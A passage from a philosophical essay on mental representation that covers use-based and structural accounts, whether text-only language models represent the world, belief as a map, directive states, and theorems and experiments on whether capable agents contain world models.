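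In the draft paper *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, Pesonen (2026) keeps the emphasis on use but drops similarity as a requirement. The Volterra–Lotka equations for predators and prey came from mechanics and chemistry, and economists later adopted them. Physicists developed the Ising model to study magnets, and social scientists now use it too. The form of the equations can't determine which of these things they describe, so Pesonen argues that the user and the purpose must matter. In one example, someone uses a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug to show where three Lithuanian cities are. The pepper mill stands for Kaunas only while the person uses it that way.

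On this view, a model represents a target if it helps its user draw useful inferences about the target for some purpose. A brain can't just declare that a pattern of activity stands for Kaunas, so Pesonen appeals to learning through action. Research on how people learn from rewards suggests that the brain picks a model that fits the current context and keeps checking the model's predictions. If they keep failing, the brain switches to another model or builds a new one.

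The planner's codes would then be about the towns because the system acquired them by driving between the towns and uses them to choose trips. If a fault swapped the codes of B and C, they would still be about the towns, but would be less adequate for choosing trips. The box of switches might also count as a representation, since it is adequate for finding the nearest town.

Pesonen concedes that, in practice, a model could hardly support correct and interesting inferences without capturing something important about its target, such as its causal structure. In the example of the objects on the table, saying that the mug is Klaipėda settles what the mug stands for, but a listener learns where Klaipėda is only because the objects are arranged as the cities are. Pesonen's disagreement with Gładziejewski is therefore smaller than it looks, since Pesonen accepts that similarity is usually why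 representations are useful and denies only that it is part of what makes something a representation.

People can misuse a model, which is a problem for any view based on use. Ruyant imagines someone trying to navigate Brussels with a map of Lisbon. If use alone determined the target, this would be a very inaccurate map of Brussels, but it seems more natural to say that it is still a map of Lisbon and its owner is misusing it. Ruyant concludes that what a model represents depends on norms of appropriate use, which come from its makers, from institutions or from established practice. Brains have no makers to consult. If someone installs the planner in a car on a different road, Pesonen's account seems to give two answers, because the system learned its model in one place and now applies it in another. It helps here to follow Cummins and distinguish what the planner is now using its codes to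 represent from what those codes do represent.

### Whether any natural relation gives content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject the assumption, behind most of these answers, that a natural relation can give a state content. They argue that a state has content only if there are conditions under which it is true or accurate, and that no natural relation can provide such conditions, including similarity, reliable correlation and biological function. A heart that stops pumping, for example, has failed to do what it evolved to do, but it hasn't misrepresented anything. They think content appears only with shared practices, above all language, in which people correct one another.

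They could accept that the planner's codes match the road, that the car reaches the nearest town because of this match, and that training preserved the codes for that reason. But they would deny that this makes the codes accurate or inaccurate. In their view, the engineers who read the codes as positions would have thoughts with content, but the planner would not.

According to Pesonen, Hutto and Myin are among the critics who accept an assumption of the theories they attack, that content requires reference. If content depends on usefulness for inference instead, their argument is much weaker. Their objection does show that success and accuracy differ, since the box of switches can succeed without accurately modelling anything. In the planner, though, the degree of match explains which trips go wrong, and it seems reasonable to call that relation accuracy, as Lee and Calder do for the rat's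 map.

### Language models trained only on text

The planner steers a car past the towns its codes are about, but some language models take in and produce only text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such a system can't learn what words mean. They imagined a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its replies may be sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut, so it seems unable to represent one.

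Structural models seem to avoid this problem, because a model can share the structure of something it has never been in contact with. Iwan Williams describes two findings that seem to support this. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave three language models prompts containing colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", and compared the resulting activations with a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from a language model's activations. Along certain directions in activation space, events lay in chronological order.

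Neither finding shows that the model represents colours, places or dates, because nobody has shown that it exploits these matches. The matches could be coincidences, but a more serious possibility is that the activations match the statistics of words, which in turn match the world. People may use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts because the colours are similar. If so, the activations of a model that relied only on patterns of word use would also match the colours, as a side effect.

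Williams splits the question of exploitation into two tests. The *causal sensitivity* test is whether later processing depends on the internal relation that matches something in the world. In an example he takes from Shea, slight differences in hue between neurons might happen to match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's hue, so the match has no effect. The *success relevance* test is whether the system does better at its task when the match is closer. For example, the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used the distances between its activity patterns, the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

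An experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick provides some evidence of causal sensitivity. They gave language models prompts that named the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the model added a particular list of numbers, or vector, to its activations, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing China, it answered "Beijing", and with Somalia it answered "Mogadishu".

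Suppose a network with only two units in a layer puts France at (2, 1), Paris at (2, 4) and Poland at (5, 1). Adding (0, 3) to the point for France gives the point for Paris, and adding it to the point for Poland gives (5, 4). If that is the point for Warsaw, the network can find a capital by adding (0, 3) to the point for its country, and the relation between the points affects its answer.

However, the intervention often failed. It had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and in many others it only moved the right city up the network's ranking of possible answers. It failed less often on other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense. Williams also says it is speculation that the network computes the step from France to Paris and then applies it to Poland. And a network that is sensitive to the addition of one vector may still make no use of distances between colours, so the test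 has to be applied to each relation separately.

### Warsaw and Kraków

The success relevance test is harder to apply to a language model, because people can describe its task in different ways. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard, so most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody has retrained the model, and someone asks it for the capital of Poland.

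| Answer | If the task is to predict the likeliest next word | If the task is to answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw" | success | failure |
| "Kraków" | failure | success |

The network has the same weights and activations in both columns. But if its task is prediction, a match between its activations and patterns of word use could fully explain its success. If its task is to answer correctly, only a match with the actual capitals could fully explain it. So what the activations are about depends partly on what the model is supposed to be doing.

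Like Shea, Williams looks to history to settle this. During pre-training, language models learn to predict the next piece of text. Pre-training doesn't reward a model for avoiding the most likely continuation when it is false, so a model with no other training has the task of producing probable text. Many models are then trained further on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide changes to the original model. Developers may ask these people to favour helpful and honest answers. Williams argues that the meaning and truth of the answers then help to explain why the model behaves as it does, so producing true answers can be part of its task.

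That is plausible, but the people giving feedback in his example probably haven't heard about Kraków either. They would reward "Warsaw", so one could say that the feedback selects for answers they *believe* to be true. Usually this makes little difference, because their beliefs about capitals mostly come from the facts. Where the two differ, the training history seems to settle what the model is about no better than it did with distance and fuel.

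Knowing the task doesn't settle which correspondence the model uses to perform it. A model that has only been pre-trained might use accurate geography as a step towards predicting text. If the text is by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capital and then work out a likely mistake. A model trained to give true answers might still find them through patterns of word use. Williams proposes changing the two correspondences separately, which should be possible because they sometimes differ. "Australia", for example, probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". An investigator could shift the activations to fit either the real capitals or the patterns of word use more closely, and see which change improves performance more.

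A 2023 study by Yida Chen and colleagues comes close to half of this experiment. They used a probe to find directions in activation space that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they moved the activations for a city away from its correct coordinates, the models became much worse at naming its country. Moving the activations closer helped only a little. Williams points out that the researchers scored the models on correct answers rather than probable text, even though the models had received only pre-training. The researchers also didn't test the rival match with patterns of word use.

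### Ruyant's contrary answer

Williams concludes that text-only training doesn't rule out representing the world, and that more experiments are needed to find out whether any model does. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have a mind?*, are more confident, and see "quite strong evidence" that language models represent the world. Ruyant thinks they don't represent it directly. On his view, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, and its makers decide what counts as appropriate when they select the training data and tune the model. Someone who talks to a chatbot is using it to imagine how a certain kind of conversation would go. Ruyant therefore doesn't consider it a defect when the chatbot makes something up, because the model isn't meant to be accurate about the world.

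He gives three reasons, which he admits are debatable. First, language models process text in pieces that may not be meaningful units. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", none of which stands for a part of the world. Second, the training data consist of text, so it is natural to conclude that the result is a model of text. Third, the makers of these systems call them models of language.

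The argument about word pieces seems the weakest. The word "Warsaw" stands for the city even though its letters don't stand for parts of it, and later layers of a network could combine word pieces in a similar way. The argument from training data is stronger, but it doesn't rule out that a network predicts text by modelling what the text is about. Another argument appeals to what the makers say, but they also advertise these systems as sources of answers and train them to be honest. Ruyant thinks such advertising encourages misuse, but it is hard to see why the name the makers chose should set the norms if their advertising doesn't.

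The two philosophers also ask somewhat different questions. Ruyant asks what a language model as a whole represents for its users, while Williams asks what states inside it represent for the model's own processing. A model could represent a class of texts for its users and still contain a map of Poland that helps it produce them. For Ruyant, the answer "Warsaw" could remain appropriate after Poland's capital had moved, but we still wouldn't know whether the network had used such a map to produce it.

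## How a model can be wrong, and how judgements are made with it

Suppose a language model uses an internal map of Poland to produce the answer "Warsaw". The map and the answer can be wrong in different ways. Since the map is a structural model and the answer looks like a judgement, the two views of representation may be compatible. A mind or a network might contain models and use them to make judgements.

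### Two ways to go wrong with a map

Daniel Williams distinguishes two ways of evaluating someone's use of a map. We can ask how well the map's layout matches the terrain, which is a matter of degree. We can also ask whether a person who points at the map and says "we are here" has picked the right spot. That looks more like a yes-or-no question, although how precise she has to be still depends on what she wants to do.

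Williams thinks the second evaluation depends on the first. A person in London can't find her location on a map of Paris. What her finger indicates also depends on the rest of the map. If she is on Red Street but points to the line for Blue Street, she wrongly indicates Blue Street because that line is related to the other lines as Blue Street is to the other streets.

This dependence is looser for printed maps, because they also have words on them. Suppose the printer drew Blue Street on the wrong side of the square but labelled it correctly. A visitor who reads the street sign and points to the label has arguably picked the right street on a bad map. Greenberg quotes John Kulvicki's description of maps as "picture-language hybrids", and here the words make up for the error in the picture. In an inner model without labels, only a state's place among the other states could determine what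 it stands for.

The planner with codes for four towns can go wrong in both ways. When a fault swapped the codes of B and C, the planner sent the car from A to C instead of to B. If the codes are correct but the planner registers the car as being at D when it is at A, it picks the town nearest to D, which is C, and the car makes the same wrong trip.

Williams applies the distinction to a simple economic model of supply and demand. Suppose that in an economist's model, demand for apples is 100 crates minus 2 for every pound of the price. She thinks the price is £20, so she predicts demand of 60 crates. She is wrong about the current state of the market if the price is really £25, and about how the market works if demand really falls by 3 crates per pound.

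Williams thinks perception is similar, since the brain uses its standing generative model to estimate the current state of the body and its surroundings. Gładziejewski describes misperception as settling on a hypothesis whose place in the model doesn't correspond to the place of the actual cause in the world. Williams also cites Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy, who say perceptual inferences tend to be more accurate the better the model captures the structure of its target.

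For Williams, a state represents cats because of its role in the model. If the model is accurate and the brain is using it to perceive, the state will reliably occur when cats are present. Many philosophers explain this the other way around, saying that the state represents cats because it reliably occurs when cats are present. Williams's account also explains how someone can imagine a cat when there isn't one.

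### A weather model with two states

Even with an accurate model, a judgement can be false. Suppose a harbour master wants to know each morning whether there will be a storm that day. Her model has two states, *storm* and *fair*. It gives a 30 per cent chance of a storm on any day, and it has the barometer falling on 80 per cent of stormy mornings and 10 per cent of fair ones. This morning the barometer falls. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a storm is

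$\dfrac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = \dfrac{0.24}{0.31} \approx 0.77$

She announces that a storm is coming and keeps the boats in.

Suppose all three of her figures are exactly right, but the day stays fair. Her judgement was false because the barometer fell on a fair morning, as it sometimes does. If she announces a storm whenever it falls, about 23 per cent of her announcements will be false, and no correction to the model would change that.

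Now suppose instead that she took her figure for storms from one bad winter, and that storms really come on only 5 per cent of days. The barometer works just as she thinks. But the correct probability of a storm after a fall is

$\dfrac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} = \dfrac{0.04}{0.135} \approx 0.30$

About 70 per cent of her announcements will now be false, mostly because of the bad figure. On days when a storm comes, her announcement will be true even though her model is wrong.

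The harbour master can't tell from one fair afternoon which kind of error she has made. After a hundred falls of the barometer she probably can, because she expects about 77 storms and will see about 30. Williams thinks that the brain can use a similar signal, the mismatch between its predictions and its sensory input. He prefers this to theories in which a system discovers its errors only when its actions fail, because a failed action reveals little about what was wrong. But a single mismatch has the same weakness. Even after a hundred falls, the harbour master would have to count storms separately to find out which of her figures to change.

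### Belief as a map

A bolder proposal is that a person's beliefs are themselves a map. In his 1929 essay *General Propositions and Causality*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (not the William Ramsey who made the argument about detectors) called belief a map by which we steer. Blumson's *Mental Maps* traces the idea from Frank Ramsey through David Armstrong and David Lewis to David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson.

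Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson point out that a map has no natural smallest piece that is true or false. Someone could cut it into many different jigsaws, and no set of pieces would be more basic than another. If beliefs form a map, a person doesn't need a separate inner state for each thing she believes. She can believe that the bridge is north of the station and that the station is south of the bridge by having one structure from which both follow. This would also help explain beliefs that people hold without ever having considered them, for which Fodor didn't want to posit inner sentences.

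Another advantage of maps, according to Camp, is that they update automatically. A cartographer who moves the mark for the bridge also changes its distance and direction from everything else on the map. Someone with a list of sentences has to find and correct each affected entry, and may miss some.

People often do miss some, which is evidence against their having a single map of everything. A defender could say that each person has several maps. Williams argues on other grounds that people have many partly separate models, which can yield contradictory predictions about the same thing. But if two of a person's maps conflict, it is unclear which one contains her belief. She may steer by different ones on different occasions.

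Blumson accepts the comparison with maps but denies that it offers an alternative to a language of thought. Maps, like languages, combine parts into complex representations by rules that can apply repeatedly. On a hill map with contour lines every 10 metres, if the innermost circle marks 100 metres, the next one out marks 90, the next 80, and so on. Blumson thinks the resemblance between a map and its terrain explains why people use maps but doesn't give maps a different kind of structure from language.

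Camp disagrees, because the parts of a map combine by standing in spatial relations that themselves represent spatial relations. But even if Blumson is right about how the parts combine, resemblance still explains the planner's successes and failures.

Another objection is that maps may be too varied to explain belief. *Using and understanding maps* argues that no single notion of representation fits every map or every use of one, which is a problem for philosophers like Frank Ramsey who treat maps as the standard example. The slogan "by which we steer" suits a hiker's map better than a map of the Roman Empire in a history book. The objection shows that the slogan must be stated more exactly, but the theory can still hold if its defenders specify which kind of map they mean.

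### What is hard to draw

The more serious difficulty is that people believe things that are hard to put on a map, including claims with "not", "all" and "or".

Maps can express a limited kind of "not" by leaving something out. If a published road map marks petrol stations, an empty stretch of road usually means that it has none. But if a friend sketches the way to a party and marks one petrol station just before a turning, nobody concludes that it is the only one on the route. Michael Rescorla argues that blank areas set maps apart from sentences, because calling one place mountainous doesn't in general imply that other places aren't. Blumson replies that people draw the same kind of conclusion from speech. If two friends are choosing between Spain and Portugal and one says Portugal is too mountainous, the other will assume that Spain isn't.

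Whoever is right about this, a blank represents only one sort of thing as absent from one place. It can't rule out a combination, as the sentence "the bridge and the station aren't both open" does.

General claims are harder still, because a mark on a map always puts something at a particular place. Frank Ramsey's essay suggests another way to deal with them, since he held that laws of nature are rules we use in judging, of the form "if I meet an F I shall regard it as a G". The harbour master's figure of 80 per cent works like such a rule, because she can apply it to any stormy morning, including unrecorded ones. So a model can contain something general without a mark for it. But people can also deny a general claim or suppose it for the sake of argument, and it isn't obvious how they could do this with a figure that only guides their inferences.

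Maps might express "or" in several ways. Camp suggests that a map could show alternatives with stripes or flashing lights. Blumson points to Charles Peirce's system of diagrams, in which writing two statements side by side asserts both and drawing a circle around something denies it. To express "A or B", one circles A, circles B, and then circles the whole, which amounts to denying that both are false. With these two devices, Peirce could express everything that "not", "and", "or" and "if" can express in elementary logic. Blumson concludes that the absence of "or" from ordinary maps is an accident. That seems too quick, because Peirce's circle is a symbol for "not" and doesn't resemble anything in the world.

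Probabilities offer a more promising solution. Rescorla describes robots that navigate by assigning probabilities to several maps and revising them as they move around. A robot that can't tell whether a wall is to its left or its right can assign a probability of 0.5 to a map with the wall on the left and 0.5 to a map with it on the right, so neither map needs an "or". Blumson objects that the probabilities, rather than the maps, handle the uncertainty here, and that a robot could also assign them to sentences. That is true, but a robot with maps and probabilities can still cope without sentences in this case.

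The same method can handle the belief that if Domingo doesn't sing, then either Dudamel will conduct or the concert will be cancelled. The three parts of this belief can each be true or false, which makes eight combinations, and the belief rules out only one of them. A model could express the belief by giving that combination a probability of zero. Each extra part adds only a few words to a sentence, but twenty parts have more than a million combinations, so a model would need a very large number of probabilities unless most of the parts were independent.

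### Supposing and asserting

Even a model that could express all these contents would not be a judgement. One calm evening, the harbour master wonders what she would expect if the barometer fell the next morning. She uses the same three figures and gets the same answer, 0.77, but she doesn't keep any boats in. If the barometer stays steady and the day is fair, she hasn't made a mistake.

On the morning when the barometer did fall, the same calculation led to a judgement because she acted on the result and would have treated a fair afternoon as a reason to think she had been wrong. This difference can be simple. In a chess program, the positions it is only considering have the same format as the current one, and differ from it only in where the program keeps them and how it uses them.

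Sentences raise the same problem as models. Someone can have the sentence "a storm is coming" in her head while only supposing it, which is why Fodor's supporters talk of a belief box. A map could go in the same box. So we can't use the fact that judgements involve commitment to decide whether they are made of sentences or maps.

Probabilities make it less clear when the harbour master commits herself. The 0.77 probability of a storm is enough for her to keep the boats in, but probably not to evacuate the town. Perhaps she makes a judgement only when she announces the storm, and the calculation before that is preparation. Or perhaps she is committed to the probability itself, and "she judges that a storm is coming" is a rough description that other people find useful. Either way, making a judgement could be one use of a model, but models also have other uses.

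### Simplified or false

If using a model can involve commitment, a deliberately inaccurate model may commit its user to something false, depending on how it simplifies. Williams distinguishes two kinds of simplification, which philosophers of science call Aristotelian and Galilean idealisation. Aristotelian idealisation leaves out whatever doesn't matter for the job. For example, the map of the London Underground preserves the connections between stations but not the real layout of the tracks. Galilean idealisation deliberately includes something untrue, as when physicists calculate with frictionless planes or economists assume that everyone knows everything.

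The same simplification can be harmless for one user and misleading for another. The London Underground map is not drawn to scale, which doesn't matter to someone counting stops, but a tourist who uses it to decide whether to walk between two stations may misjudge the distance.

Suppose the harbour master saves time by pretending that the barometer never falls on a fair day. Her 10 per cent probability of a fall on a fair day becomes zero, and the probability of a storm after a fall becomes 0.24/0.24, or 1. This assumption is false, but the simplified model works as well as the accurate one for deciding about the boats, since she keeps them in either way. If she used it to set the price of storm insurance, she would charge too much. If she forgot that she had simplified, she would think a fair afternoon after a fall was impossible.

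In this case it seems best to say that the model is inaccurate but that she hasn't made a false judgement, because she knows about the simplification and relies on it only where it does no harm. This is harder to say of a brain or a network, which may have no record that one of its figures is a simplification. We would then have to look at which tasks depend on the inaccurate part and whether the inaccuracy makes the system worse at them.

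### States that direct

The judgements and models discussed so far are about how things are, but other inner states are about what to do. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls these descriptive and directive representations, and argues that philosophers have mostly neglected the directive kind. Ruth Millikan's example of a directive representation is a blueprint. A blueprint isn't false if the result fails to match it, and the same is true of Camp's drugstore plan when it went to the staff as an order.

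A blueprint doesn't fit either view neatly. It isn't a judgement, because it doesn't commit anyone to a claim about what exists. It looks like a structural model, but at first there is no house for it to match. William Ramsey suggested to Ward that someone reasoning with a surrogate could conclude either that the target is like the surrogate or that she should make the target like it.

Millikan also thinks that some representations, which she calls "pushmi-pullyu", both describe and direct. The groove in Cummins's toy car may be an example, since it has the shape of the track and steers the wheels.

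Something can produce behaviour without being a directive representation. The heart's contractions send oxygen around the body, but it would be strange to say that they represent a command to do so. Ward calls states like these triggers. They are the directive counterpart of the detectors that William Ramsey refused to count as representations.

To separate the two, Ward proposes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific contribution to bringing about an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex, an area of the brain involved in planning movement, might lead the monkey to grasp an object with different fingers or from different starting positions. A person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. A nerve cell in the spinal cord does not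 meet the condition, because it can make its muscle contract in only one way. The contribution must be specific to exclude states that contribute to almost everything, such as those that keep a person balanced while she throws a ball.

By this test, the box of four switches that replaced the planner contains only triggers, because each switch always produces the same trip. A destination setting would be a directive representation if it could bring the car to C by a second road when the first was closed.

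The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a different behaviour. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if those are two behaviours, its state passes the test. Ward considers two replies. We could choose which differences matter according to the purpose of the explanation, but then whether something is a representation would depend on what we were trying to explain. Or we could count two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently, though Ward admits this idea needs more work.

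In a tradition going back to David Lewis, a signal is more like a command the more consistently its receiver responds with the same action. This sounds like the opposite of Ward's proposal, but Ward replies that these theorists assume the signal is a representation and ask only what kind of content it has. That seems fair, though Ward accepts that many of the "motor commands" neuroscientists describe would no longer count as representations.

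A system that can reach one outcome in several ways needs a way to choose among them, and a model can provide one. Williams borrows Dan Ryder's example of a model of a sink, with variables for the tap positions and the flow and temperature of the water. Someone can enter the tap positions and read off the temperature, or enter the temperature she wants and read off how to turn the taps. A value of 40 degrees is an estimate in the first case and a goal in the second.

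If the water then comes out cold, her model of the sink may be wrong, or she may have misread the position of a tap. She may also have entered 15 degrees by mistake while the model worked perfectly. In that case she set a goal she did not intend, but the model did not misrepresent the sink.

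## Whether competent behaviour requires a model of causes

If Craik was right that models let an animal try out alternatives before it acts, then a system that acts well in many situations ought to contain a model of how its surroundings work. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued instead that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from sensing and reacting without any inner representation. Since then, some researchers have tried to prove that capable agents must have models, while others have trained networks that perform well and checked whether they contain them.

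### What Conant and Ashby proved

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their theorem is much weaker than the title, which became a slogan. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must take one fixed action in each state. Roughly, this is because choosing at random between two actions with different results never makes the outcome more predictable than always choosing the better one. Conant and Ashby call this pairing of states with actions a model.

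Suppose a greenhouse heater has three settings. A good regulator might use "high" in cold weather, "medium" in mild weather and "low" in warm weather, so that its settings match the weather one for one. But if the greenhouse is so well insulated that "low" keeps the temperature steady in any weather, the best rule is to always use "low". That rule also counts as a model, although it contains no information about the weather.

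Even the rule with three settings is not a model in Craik's sense. His models can be run forwards to predict what an untried action would do, but the rule, like the box of four switches that replaced the planner, cannot predict what using "high" on a warm day would do. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* adds that the theorem relies on premises very unlikely to hold in real settings.

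### Agents that cope when causes change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a result much closer to Craik's idea. Their agent makes a single decision, which doesn't affect the conditions its success depends on, just as keeping boats in harbour doesn't affect the weather. No decision is best under all conditions. Someone changes the environment, for example by fixing one of its variables, and tells the agent about the change but gives it no chance to practise. If the agent still decides as well as possible after every such change, and after every random mixture of such changes, an investigator can work out from its decisions which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. The investigator needs to know the agent's goal, but doesn't need to look inside the agent.

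Suppose that, compared with keeping the boats in, sending them out gains 10 on a fair day and loses 10 on a stormy one. Imagine that an experimenter can control the weather, and that low pressure brings a storm with a probability $p$ of 0.8. If she sets the pressure low, sending the boats out is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 on average, so a good harbour master keeps them in. If she guarantees a fair day, he sends them out. Now she announces a lottery, in which she sets the pressure low with probability $q$ and otherwise guarantees a fair day. He should switch from one decision to the other when

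$q(10 - 20p) + (1 - q) \times 10 = 0$

With $p$ at 0.8, this happens when $q$ is 0.625. An investigator who knows the gains and losses but not $p$ can vary $q$, see that the harbour master switches at 0.625, and work out that $p$ is 0.8.

If she repeats this with high pressure and finds a lower probability of storms, she can conclude that pressure affects storms. If she moves the barometer's needle by hand, a good harbour master will ignore it and switch at the same point whether the needle is up or down, so his decisions also show that the needle doesn't cause storms.

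Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt prove a second theorem that allows for them. An agent's *regret* is how much less it gains on average than the best possible agent. When regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows roughly in proportion to it, and the recovered model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

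One could object that the theorem's conclusion is already in its premise, because a harbour master who always decides correctly after someone has moved the needle is obviously treating the needle as an effect of the weather. The objection has some merit, but the theorem also covers causal relations among variables the agent never observes, and shows that all of them can be recovered from one kind of decision. The more serious limitation is that no ordinary agent copes with changes to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal structure.

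### Agents that reach many goals

Richens and colleagues consider agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The environment has finitely many states and its rules never change. The agent can see which state it is in and can reach every state from every other. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between two such sequences. A goal's depth is its number of steps. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance, so $\delta$ is a kind of failure rate.

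The "world model" in this theorem is a table of probabilities. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it gives the probability $P$ that the next state will be $s'$. The theorem states that one can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\dfrac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$

For an event with a probability of 0.5, a perfect agent that handles goals of depth 51 gives an error of at most 0.1, and depth 201 lowers this bound to 0.05. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate at depth 51 gives an error of at most about 0.14. But for an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound for the perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the event's probability. So an agent can meet the theorem's conditions while missing rare events entirely.

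The method of recovery again looks for the point where the agent's choice changes. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 70 per cent of the time. An investigator asks it to push the door ten times and lets it choose whether to aim for at most $r$ openings or more than $r$. If the two goals require different first moves, the robot's first move shows which one it has chosen. With $r$ at 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, at about 65 per cent. With $r$ at 7, "at most 7" is better, at about 62 per cent. A perfect robot therefore switches at 7, and the investigator can infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.64 and 0.73. With a hundred pushes, the robot switches at 70, which narrows the range to between about 0.69 and 0.70.

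This result does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. A robot that wants to get outside immediately only has to know which of two doors is more likely to open. It will choose the front door whether the front and back doors' probabilities of opening are 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.51 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can use the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, to put useful limits on the probabilities.

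They also tested the method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the recovered probabilities was low, and fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The original theorem doesn't cover environments that the agent can only partly observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that a version of the conclusion holds there.

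The recovered table describes the effects of actions, but it can leave out other causes. Suppose the air pressure and a barometer's needle always change together. An agent could reach every goal with a table that predicts both but doesn't show which causes the other. The agent would need to know the direction of cause only if someone might tamper with the pressure or the needle. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with changes to the environment.

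### Whether the recovered model is inside the agent

An agent might not use a model that an investigator can calculate from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues accept this, and say their theorem shows that a model is encoded in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) but doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

Suppose an engineer works out the robot's best move for every goal and situation, stores the moves in a table, and throws away her calculations. The robot looks up each move. It meets the theorem's conditions, and an investigator could infer from its choices that the door opens 70 per cent of the time. But no entry in the table stands for the stiffness of the door, and the robot never uses any relation between entries. It therefore has no structural model by the standard that the planner met and the thermostat failed. *What Does it Mean for a Neural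 Network to Learn* takes the same view of a table that predicts positions in noughts and crosses.

Richens and colleagues argue that a capable network's activations must encode a model, because its actions depend on its activations. This is true only in a fairly weak sense of "encode". The investigator has to collect the robot's choices for many goals before she can calculate the 0.7, so it doesn't follow that she could read it from the activations at any one moment.

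As with chess, though, a table is unrealistic. With 20 states, someone could set about ten trillion sequences of ten states as goals, and a network can't have memorised answers to goals it has never encountered. It probably calculates its answers from something more compact, and probabilities like 0.7 are an obvious candidate. But it might instead store separate switching points, 7 for ten pushes and 70 for a hundred, with no single internal state that determines both.

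The term "world model" can obscure the difference between encoding a model and using one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term to learned simulators, video generators and much else, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. If so, the table-driven robot has a world model, but we can't infer from this how the robot works.

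### Good routes from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used taxi rides in Manhattan to test the connection between competence and models. They generated routes between real pick-up and drop-off points on a street network of 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and transformers learned to predict the next direction. Some trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, some on 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers varied street lengths to imitate traffic, and some on 91 million random walks.

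The networks gave valid routes for 96 to 99 per cent of new pairs of places. Ninety-seven per cent of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, but legality is a weak test. In a version of Connect Four with a thousand rows, where players drop discs into columns until the whole board is full, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions because the columns are hardly ever full.

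The researchers therefore used a stricter test. Two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination can legally continue in the same ways. A network whose map represents that corner as a single place should accept the same continuations after both routes. The researchers also introduced random detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones.

| Training routes | Probe reads current intersection | Same continuations at same corner (1 is perfect) | Valid routes with 1% detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
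|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

Finally, Vafa and colleagues drew a map from the random-walk network's directions. Their method added a false street only when it could not fit a route onto the real ones. The resulting map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. A map drawn from correct directions, with random errors inserted at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real Manhattan.

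The networks trained on shortest paths don't contradict the theorems, because they performed well only while nobody interfered, and the theorems don't cover agents like that. The random-walk network is harder to reconcile with them. It completed 97 per cent of its routes even when each turn had a 50 per cent chance of being replaced, yet it often treated the same corner differently depending on how it had got there.

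But the network may still have had something like a good "you are here" marker on an incoherent map, since the probe could read its current intersection 99 per cent of the time. The test is also strict, because it counts the network as accepting any turn to which the network gives more than a 1 per cent probability. Slight tendencies that rarely affect a journey can therefore lower the score, though the researchers also tried other thresholds. The napkin map of the cathedral would fail such a test too.

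### Orbits without forces

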